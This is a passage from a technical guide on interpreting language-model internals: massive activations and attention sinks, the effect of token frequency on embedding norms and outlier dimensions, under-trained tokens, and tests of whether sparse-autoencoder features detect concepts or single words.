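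Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can still use the first word of a prompt because the layers before the spike process the word's meaning and pass it to other tokens through attention. If so, researchers have to look for that meaning on later tokens.

The derivation also predicts fixed ratios between the spike values. The spike dimensions have nearly the same trigger direction, so dividing one output by another cancels (s·h)² and leaves only the ratio of their gains. The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for one hidden state of Llama 2 7B fit this prediction:

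2,622 / 1,547 ≈ 1.69

802 / 477 ≈ 1.68

The four values come from two tokens, each with spikes in the same two dimensions. The smaller pair has a norm of about 933, almost exactly the average that Wang and colleagues measured for first tokens in this model. The smaller pair therefore probably belongs to the first token, and the larger pair to the full stop or line break.

### Zeroing the spikes and fixing them at their means

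To test whether these values matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the model continue as normal. They either set the values to zero or set each one to its average over 100 texts. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

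| Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing four values left the model unable to do them. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Llama 2 13B showed the same pattern. Its perplexity was 4.88 when unchanged, 5,729 with the spikes set to zero, and 4.88 with the spikes set to their means.

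The model therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the text. They work like the constant in y = 3x + 1,000. Removing the 1,000 makes every answer wrong, but you can't learn x from it because it is the same for every x. Later blocks have learned weights that rely on the large values being present. Removing those values also changes the scale of everything else on that token. In the example above, the root mean square would fall from 46.4 to 0.4, so the next block would receive the small entries at more than 100 times their usual size.

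In tests on two other collections of text, the model made almost no use of the small differences in these values between texts. Setting the values to their means removed any information the differences might carry about the text, but raised perplexity only from 7.85 to 7.86 on one collection and from 8.57 to 8.59 on the other.

Therefore, if zeroing an activation makes the model perform much worse, that is weak evidence that the activation represents something in the prompt. A better test is to replace the value with its mean for the same kind of token and the same dimension, which keeps the constant part of the value and removes only the part that varies with the text.

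### Whether spikes cause attention sinks

Spike tokens are often also attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Normalisation may explain this, because it makes every spike token enter an attention block as nearly the same vector. Each head therefore computes nearly the same key for it in every prompt. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match other keys, so most of the attention goes to the spike token.

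Sun, Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that spikes cause attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, spikes appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Those tokens add almost the same vector to the attention output at every position, so Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses the spikes to add a constant to that output.

In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether these large values and attention sinks can occur separately. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

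| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

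The three changes to normalisation shrank the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the sink ratio stayed close to the standard model's or rose. Training only on later positions made spikes ten times as large but produced far fewer sinks. So large spikes are neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks.

These results don't settle what the spikes do in a model that has already learned to rely on them, so researchers also have to intervene in trained models. Mao and colleagues changed the trigger dimension of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. With the original trigger value of about 8.8, the share was 0.89. When they overwrote the trigger with −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 0.46.

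This supports the causal claim, with two reservations. Setting the trigger to zero left the share near 0.89, and the share fell only when the trigger was pushed well below zero, far from its normal value. A share of 0.46 is also hard to interpret, because the first token always gives all its attention to itself. In a ten-token text with attention spread evenly, the first token would have an average share of 0.29.

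In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three main spike dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the network, and found that the effect on attention to the start marker depends on the model. The start marker's share of attention fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B, barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550), and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. Prediction got much worse in all three models, but holding random dimensions the same way had little effect.

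Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two models use an older normalisation method. The models also differ in size and in how they encode position, and the test used only eight texts, so the exact reason is uncertain. But the 2024 claim seems right for at least some Llama models as trained, and wrong as a general rule. An investigator who finds that a token receives most of the attention still has to measure its activations to know whether it has a spike.

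### Designs that shrink or move the spikes

An extra normalisation step after each block reduces spikes by limiting how much the block can add to the residual stream at once. Another approach gives attention heads a substitute for sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations.

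Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by a factor computed from the current hidden state. A head can then reduce its output when that output would not be useful, without directing attention to a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that using a separate gate for each head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, without worsening perplexity. Gates that did not depend on the current hidden state left most of the sinks in place, along with activations of nearly 2,000.

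Some recent models use full attention in only some layers. The other layers use methods that take less compute and compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public models of this kind in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. The models came from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families and had up to 397 billion parameters. They found spikes just before the full-attention layers instead of one long plateau. In a smaller research model they traced in detail, layer 11 wrote the spike, and layer 12, a full-attention layer, used the token as a sink and then cancelled most of the spike. When full-attention layers are closer together, the spikes join up into plateaus. In these models, a jump just before a full-attention layer is therefore normal, even in the middle of the network.

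Gates do not remove the pattern completely. When Su and colleagues trained hybrid models with gates on the full-attention layers, the spikes became much smaller but stayed in the same places. Qwen3.5 has such gates and still has spikes. An investigator may therefore find the usual pattern in a gated model at values too small to count as massive activations.

Removing the spikes in hybrid models also hurts performance. In six research models, Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest values on the first token before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of physical common sense, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest test of finding a detail in a long text. In two of the models, replacing the values with the dimension's mean also reduced accuracy on retrieval tasks. This is consistent with the 2024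 result, because the 2024 experiment kept the spike at its usual size, whereas replacing it with the dimension's mean suppressed it. For example, if a dimension is 2,500 on one token and 0.2 on 999 others, its mean over all tokens is only 2.7.

### A recognition checklist

A value that meets all four conditions is almost certainly a spike of this kind, and its size is not evidence about the word or the instruction. If it meets only some, the exceptions in each item may explain why.

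1. **Position.** The token is the first in the full prompt, including any system prompt and start marker, or it is an early punctuation mark or a small word such as "of". To check a first token, put a few unrelated words before it and measure again. The spike should move to the new first token. In Mistral-7B without a start marker, it will be on the first full stop instead.

2. **Fixed dimensions.** The value is in a dimension that also spikes in unrelated texts. The main ones are 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B, 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B. For other models, the investigator can find them by running a handful of unrelated texts and listing the largest values on the first token at a middle layer.

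3. **Fixed ratios.** The spike dimensions rise together and in proportion. In Llama 2 7B, the larger value is about 1.7 times the smaller one and has the opposite sign. In Llama 2 13B, the ratio is about 1.6 and both values are negative. If "Reply" has 800 in one spike dimension of Llama 2 7B, the other should be close to 470 in size. A large value in only one of the two would need another explanation.

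4. **Constancy across prompts.** The value barely changes when the text does. Over 100 texts, the standard deviation of the largest value was 5.5% of its mean in Llama 2 7B and 1.1% in Llama 2 13B. The comparison should use the same kind of token each time, because a first token and a full stop can have spikes of very different sizes in the same dimension.

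## Testing whether word frequency explains the value

A large value that isn't a spike may still have little to do with the instruction. "Must" is a common word, and some internal values are systematically higher or lower on common words than on rare ones. If other tokens about as common as "must" have similar values, frequency may be enough to explain a value of 12.

### How training leaves frequency in a model

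Word counts are extremely uneven. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) reports that "the" makes up about 5.9% of all words in large English corpora and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%. At those rates, a model trained on a trillion words would process "the" about 59 billion times and "isotropy" about 35,000 times.

These counts affect two sets of token vectors. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text. The output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into scores, also has one vector for each token, but all of these change at every training step. The correct next token's vector moves towards the hidden state and the others move away from it, so a rare token's output vector moves away from other words' hidden states at nearly every step.

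The vectors of rare words also keep more of their random starting values. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that this was still true at the end of training, whereas the vectors of frequent words settled early.

Uneven word counts also affect predictions. A model that guessed "the" at every position would be right about 6% of the time without using the text, so training encourages a general bias towards common words.

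Common words may have larger or smaller activations than rare words, depending on which vectors researchers measure, in which model and at which layer.

### Norm and information gain in static embeddings

The clearest results come from static embeddings, an older kind of word vector that is the same in every context. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied a method called skip-gram with negative sampling. It trains vectors to tell a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random. They found that the squared norm of a word's vector rises almost linearly with its information gain, which is how much the word's presence changes the probabilities of the words around it. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

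KL(w) = Σ p(c | w) × ln[p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of context word c in the whole corpus, p(c | w) is its share among the neighbours of w, and the sum runs over all context words. Suppose there are only three:

| Context word | Whole corpus | Near "with" | Near "lawsuit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| "court" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "music" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

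KL("lawsuit") = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.80) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ −0.235 + 0.677 − 0.035 = 0.407

For "with", the same sum is about 0.002, because the mix of words near it is almost the same as in the whole corpus. In a real corpus of 17 million words, Oyama and colleagues measured 0.04 for "the" and 11.31 for "rajonas", a Lithuanian word for "district". Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a straight line explained 83% of the variation.

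This is because the method models a word's neighbours starting from a baseline that reflects how common each context word is. The word's vector only has to encode how its neighbours differ from that baseline, so a word with typical neighbours has a vector close to the average. When the differences are small, the KL divergence is about half the squared distance from the average vector, after rescaling to account for the spread of the context vectors.

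But part of the relationship is spurious. Suppose a meaningless word occurs once in the three-word corpus, next to one randomly chosen neighbour. If that neighbour is "the", the KL divergence is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. If it is "court" or "music", the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. The average, weighted by the probability of each neighbour, is 0.64, so meaningless words like this one would on average seem more informative than "lawsuit", which has a divergence of 0.407.

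To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, which kept every word's count but destroyed the real associations. They then subtracted the average KL divergence in the shuffled versions from the original value. Retraining the vectors on each shuffled corpus would have taken too much computation, so to correct the norms they grouped words by frequency and subtracted the 3rd percentile of the squared norms in each group, which they treated as the part due to frequency.

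The correction made the norm a much better measure of meaning. Its score for telling proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.656 to 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another test was to pick the more general word in pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin". The uncorrected squared norm largely tracked word count, so it picked correctly in 94% of pairs where the general word was more common, but in only 25% where it was rarer. After the correction, the figures were 76% and 62%.

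### Why studies disagree about common words

In some other static embeddings, common words have longer vectors. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) cites earlier work in which the norm rises with the logarithm of frequency. A likely reason is that embedding methods use different baselines. Yokoi and colleagues distinguish methods whose baseline follows word frequencies, which give rare and informative words long vectors, from methods that start with all words equally likely, where the vectors themselves must encode how common each word is.

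Results for BERT conflict as well, partly because papers use "norm" for different things. BERT gives a word a new vector in every sentence, so researchers can average the lengths of those vectors or measure the length of their average. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, connect the two with an identity:

mean squared norm = squared norm of the mean vector + variance

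In BERT's sixth layer, the vectors for "once" have a mean squared norm of 494.1, which is the sum of the squared norm of their mean (239.9) and their variance (254.2). For "winked", the mean squared norm is 485.6, the sum of 404.5 and 81.1. Individual vectors for the two words are about equally long, but those for "once", the more frequent word, point in more varied directions, so their average is shorter. Across the vocabulary, the mean squared norm stayed flat as word frequency rose, while the norm of the mean vector fell and the variance grew.

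Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues also measured the norm of the mean vector, but in BERT's final layer, and found that it rises with log frequency. The correlation was 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for very common function words. The results may conflict because the studies used different layers, or because one studied whole words and the other studied tokens. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira chose tokens after finding that averaging the pieces of a word distorted their results.

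An investigator who finds a large norm on one occurrence of "must" should compare it with the norms of other single occurrences. BERT is a poor guide to how much these norms vary because, unlike GPT-2 and Llama, it normalises the hidden state itself after each block, which keeps the norms nearly constant.

Studies of embedding tables in newer models disagree too. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) takes it as established that frequent tokens have smaller norms. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's coordinates. The first normalisation step evened out the norms, but the token's count could still be recovered afterwards, so normalising activations doesn't remove information about token frequency.

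In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found mostly the opposite direction in the input embeddings of four open-weight models. They estimated frequencies from 540 MB of public text.

| Model | Never-trained tokens | Median ordinary token | Highest point of the curve | Frequency at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1 in 5,600 |
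| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1 in 180,000 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1 in 56,000 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.75 | No peak |

In the first three models, the norm rises with frequency to a peak and then falls. The two Qwen models have the same vocabulary but peak at very different frequencies, so the tokeniser doesn't determine where the peak occurs. In Qwen3.8-27B, the norms of the output vectors have almost no correlation with frequency (0.03).

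The choice of matrix also mattered in another model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with separate input and output matrices and one with a single matrix for both. After 20 billion tokens of training, the norms in the separate input matrix had barely moved from their starting values. In the output matrix and the shared matrix, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for more frequent tokens.

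### Outlier dimensions and the word being read

Frequency can also affect single dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) made the first direct link between outlier dimensions and the frequency of the token being read, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Disabling dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT removed only 48 of its 110 million parameters, but accuracy on a test of sentence relationships fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

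They then ran ordinary text through BERT and correlated the size of each outlier value with the token's frequency in data like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions, but it varied by layer. It was strongest in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308. A correlation at one layer therefore doesn't show that frequency explains a value at another.

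To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on different versions of the text. The table shows each model's accuracy on the same test, and the last column shows its accuracy after disabling the outlier dimension whose loss does the most damage.

| Training text | Full model | Outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A separator marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
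| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making the counts more even nearly removed the effect, but the replacements also damaged the text and produced a weaker model, which could be part of the reason. The second row also complicates the frequency explanation, because making the most frequent marker much rarer left a more damaging outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on this dimension because it had no second one. The experiment supports a causal role for frequency but doesn't separate its effect from those of the damaged text and weaker model.

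### Outlier dimensions and the word being predicted

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found a different link in the last layer of models that predict the next token. They gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and defined an outlier dimension as one whose median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. The table shows the effect of setting them to zero.

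| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distinct tokens predicted before | Distinct tokens predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
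| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, removing the outliers made predictions more varied. When the researchers kept only the outliers, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens across the 50,000 passages, and predicted "the" in 15,272 of them. The outliers therefore push these five models towards common words. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and StableLM behaves differently for reasons that are still unclear.

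The outliers raise the score of common words even when a common word would be wrong. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, they still added about 5 to the score of "the", as much as when the model predicted "the", so a large value in an outlier dimension is compatible with either prediction. When the model predicted "States", the other 5,084 dimensions outweighed the outliers. For example, if the outliers add 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", while the other dimensions add 3 and 12, "States" wins by 13 to 8.

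The relevant frequency is that of the next token. In "You must reply in French.", the last-layer state at "must" produces scores for possible next words, such as "be" and "reply". The frequency of "must" matters one position earlier, at "You", where "must" is a possible prediction. Someone who correlates last-layer values with the frequency of the token being read could miss the effect completely.

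The two papers also report opposite effects. Removing outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often, but it made most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that this is because the papers used different models and defined outliers differently. BERT is also trained differently. It predicts hidden tokens at their own positions, which makes it harder to separate the word being read from the word being predicted.

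### Under-trained tokens

At the other extreme, some tokens rarely or never occur in a model's training data, because developers often build the tokeniser on one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of the "glitch tokens" that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in 2023 after finding that these tokens provoked strange replies.

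Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find unused tokens from a model's weights. If the input and output matrices are separate, an unused token's input embedding stays at its starting value or shrinks towards zero through weight decay, so its norm is usually small. If the model uses one matrix for both, the norm is less reliable. But training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens away from the same hidden states, so they point in a similar direction, and researchers can search for that direction instead.

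They checked the method on OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Its measures correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. They then prompted the model to repeat each token and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 qualified, and 175 of these were among the 993 ranked most suspicious based on the weights. The method found 92% of the under-trained tokens, but most of the tokens it flagged worked normally.

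Zhang and colleagues studied four models whose vocabularies have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. Thirteen of those bytes can't occur in valid text in the standard encoding. In all four models, the tokens for exactly these 13 bytes had norms far below those of trained tokens. Three other bytes never appeared in the researchers' 540 MB sample either, but their tokens had norms in the usual range, so the models had evidently processed them during training.

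A norm is much less useful for estimating how often a token appeared. In Qwen3.8-27B, norm-based estimates for the legal bytes outside the basic English character set were within a factor of about four of the text-based estimates. In Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, they were 50 to 60 times too low because these tokens lie beyond the peak of the curve, where the norm falls as frequency rises. The weights also combine the effects of pretraining and later training, and a norm doesn't show which documents contained the token.

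Under-trained tokens don't always have small norms. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the largest output vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. Lists of glitch tokens also don't transfer well between models. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although they use the same tokeniser.

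"Must" is too common for rarity to explain its value. But if an odd username or a fragment of code has an extreme value, the investigator should check whether the model can repeat that token before looking for a meaning in the value.

### A frequency-matched comparison

The test needs a frequency for each token rather than each word, because " must" with a leading space and "Must" with a capital are usually separate vocabulary entries. The best source is the model's own training data. If that isn't public, the investigator can run the model's tokeniser over a similar corpus. GPT-2's token IDs also give a rough frequency ranking, since rarer tokens tend to have higher IDs. The rank correlation between token ID and count in a large web corpus was −0.725.

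The control tokens should match "must" in three ways:

- **Frequency.** Their counts should be within a factor of about two of the count for "must".
- **Position.** They should be equally far into the text, preferably after the same words, as in "You should reply in French."
- **Part of speech.** Other modal verbs, such as "should" and "might", are closer matches than nouns.

The investigator should first remove the spike tokens, which in some models include function words, because a single activation in the thousands can determine the whole result.

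If there are too few close matches, a regression can use tokens of all frequencies:

expected value = a + b × log₁₀(occurrences per million tokens)

The regression should use the logarithm of the token counts because they differ by factors of up to a million. Each distinct token should contribute one average value, or common tokens such as "the" will dominate the fit. For a value in the last layers, the regression also needs a term for the frequency of the predicted token.

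Suppose the fit gives a = 2 and b = 2, and "must" occurs 1,000 times per million tokens. The expected value is 2 + 2 × log10(1,000) = 8, so the observed value of 12 is 4 higher than expected. If the other tokens typically fall within 1.5 of the line, frequency doesn't fully explain the value. Now suppose five modal verbs of similar frequency, each placed after "You", have values of 11.5, 10.9, 11.2, 12.1 and 11.3. Their mean is 11.4, and one of the five values is higher than the value for "must".

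| Comparison for "must" | Expected value | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| A token that occurs once per million | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Regression on log frequency | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Matched modal verbs | 11.4 | 0.6 |

The first row shows why the choice of average matters. Yokoi and colleagues point out that an unweighted average over a vocabulary mostly reflects rare words, which make up little of any real text. Almost every token in an ordinary instruction can look extreme compared with that average.

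A straight-line fit can also miss a real effect. If values rise with frequency and then fall, as the norms do in three of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the fitted slope may be close to zero. Plotting the values first will reveal the curve, and comparing tokens within narrow frequency bands avoids the problem.

### When frequency and meaning go together

Controlling for frequency can remove the effect the investigator is looking for. Suppose a dimension is 12 on every modal verb and 6 on every noun, and frequency has no effect on it. If each modal verb in the sample occurs 1,000 times per million tokens and each noun 10 times, a regression on log10 frequency will have a slope of 3 and predict exactly 12 for "must", so frequency will seem to explain the value completely.

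To separate the effect of word frequency from that of being a modal verb, the sample should include rarer modal verbs, such as "shall", and common nouns, such as "people". If the value is still 12 on "shall" and 6 on "people", frequency does not explain it.

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors was too low for frequent words, compared with human judgements. Common words tend to have more meanings, which could have explained the gap. But the gap remained after the researchers controlled for the number of meanings and other factors, so frequency seems to have an effect of its own.

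Matching on part of speech carries a similar risk. In the "must" example, comparison with other modal verbs removed 3.4 of the 4 points left by the regression. Those 3.4 points could reflect the verbs' shared grammar or something they mean, since "must", "should" and "may" can all express what someone is required or allowed to do. Subtracting the average of the modal verbs would remove a representation of obligation if the model had one. The investigator should therefore report the value before and after matching, and treat the difference as unexplained until a test separates grammar from meaning.

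## Testing whether the value belongs to a particular word

Suppose an SAE feature has a value of 12 on "must" in "You must reply in French", and neither a spike nor word frequency explains it. A feature browser may label this feature "obligation". The label could be right, or the feature could respond to the word "must" whatever the sentence means. Ordinary text rarely helps distinguish these explanations, because "must" usually expresses obligation. An investigator therefore needs texts where "must" has a different meaning, and texts that express obligation in other words.

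### How a word detector gets a high-level label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) explains the automated procedure that produces most labels. Software collects passages on which a feature is active, and a language model describes what they have in common. Another model then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

A feature that detects a single word can easily pass this check. Suppose a feature responds only to "must", and 95% of passages containing "must" express an obligation, so "statements of obligation" fairly describes its examples. Suppose also that the check uses 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it isn't, and 5 of the inactive ones express an obligation in other words. The description then correctly predicts whether the feature is active in 190 of the 200 passages (95%), even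 though the feature doesn't detect obligation.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two sentences that separate a word from its usual meaning. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without backtracking. They also examined 1,000 random features of a standard SAE and classed only 17.2% as high-level. A feature counted as high-level if one idea linked at least six of its ten strong examples and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them.

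### Selecting features that seem to detect reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure that also works for other concepts. Earlier studies had labelled features as "reasoning features" because they were more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for one of those words would also be more active on them.

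They began by selecting candidates in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of worked reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here m₁ and m₂ are the feature's mean activations on reasoning and other texts, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. If the means are 14 and 5 and the standard deviations are 12 and 8, s is about 10.2 and d is about 0.88. If the activations are also normally distributed, a random reasoning text would have a higher activation than a random web text about 73% of the time.

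The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. Their activations clearly differed on average between the two kinds of text, but the distributions overlapped a lot.

### Inserting the words into unrelated text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's mean activation. They inserted three of the top ten tokens into 500 web texts and compared the feature's activation on these with its activation on 500 web texts without the insertions. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text. They tried eight kinds of insertion, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding common two- and three-token phrases. They classified each feature by the largest effect among the eight. The last column of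 this table shows how often a text with the insertion would have a higher activation than one without it, assuming normal distributions.

| Class | Cohen's d | p-value | Higher activation with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | At least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 56–64% |
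| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or p-value of 0.05 or more | – | Usually below 56% |

They ran the experiment in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning texts (difficult maths problems or general questions) or ranking method. This table shows the percentage of candidates in each class for five of these configurations.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
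|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Maths | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Ma and colleagues report that injection activated 45–90% of candidates in the 14 main configurations. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43–96%. Both ranges include weak effects. Injection had a large effect on 23–66% of candidates in the main configurations, but on only 1% in one of the others. So dependence on single words is common, but its strength varies greatly between models.

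The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after three tokens were inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only 36%. A few features with very large activations probably account for much of the difference.

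These comparisons used web text with nothing inserted. A stricter version would also insert equally common words that don't activate the feature, to measure the effect of disturbing the text.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases written by a language model

Many candidates remained context-dependent, so Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them in each configuration with another method. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and strongest examples and asked it to guess what pattern the feature detected. To separate the pattern from reasoning, Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

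A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as one if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 tested with other models or ranking methods. One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to phrases that begin with a purpose and continue with words like "first" and "need". It was active on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, but not on paraphrased reasoning about image captions. Another feature responded to "separately" and "individually", even in advice on packing china.

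This standard is strict. A feature that responded to 90% of valid paraphrases would still have an 89% chance of at least three failures in 50 independent attempts. But 75% of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds failed within two rounds, meaning that at least three of the first ten paraphrases didn't activate them.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. A text about packing china step by step has no mathematics but does describe a plan. In another case, the original solution to a problem about stickers included first-person planning, while the paraphrase mostly stated the calculation. A feature for explicit planning could respond correctly in both cases and still fail the test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the broad label "reasoning" than against narrower labels such as "announcing the next step".

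Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study on three features in Gemma-3-12B, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest observed activation. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with the first feature and 10.0% with the second, and was unchanged with the third. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, but several are large. The drops are weak evidence of what the features represent, because adding a large vector in almost any direction can damage a model's answers.

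### Why a sparsity penalty can keep the cue and lose the content

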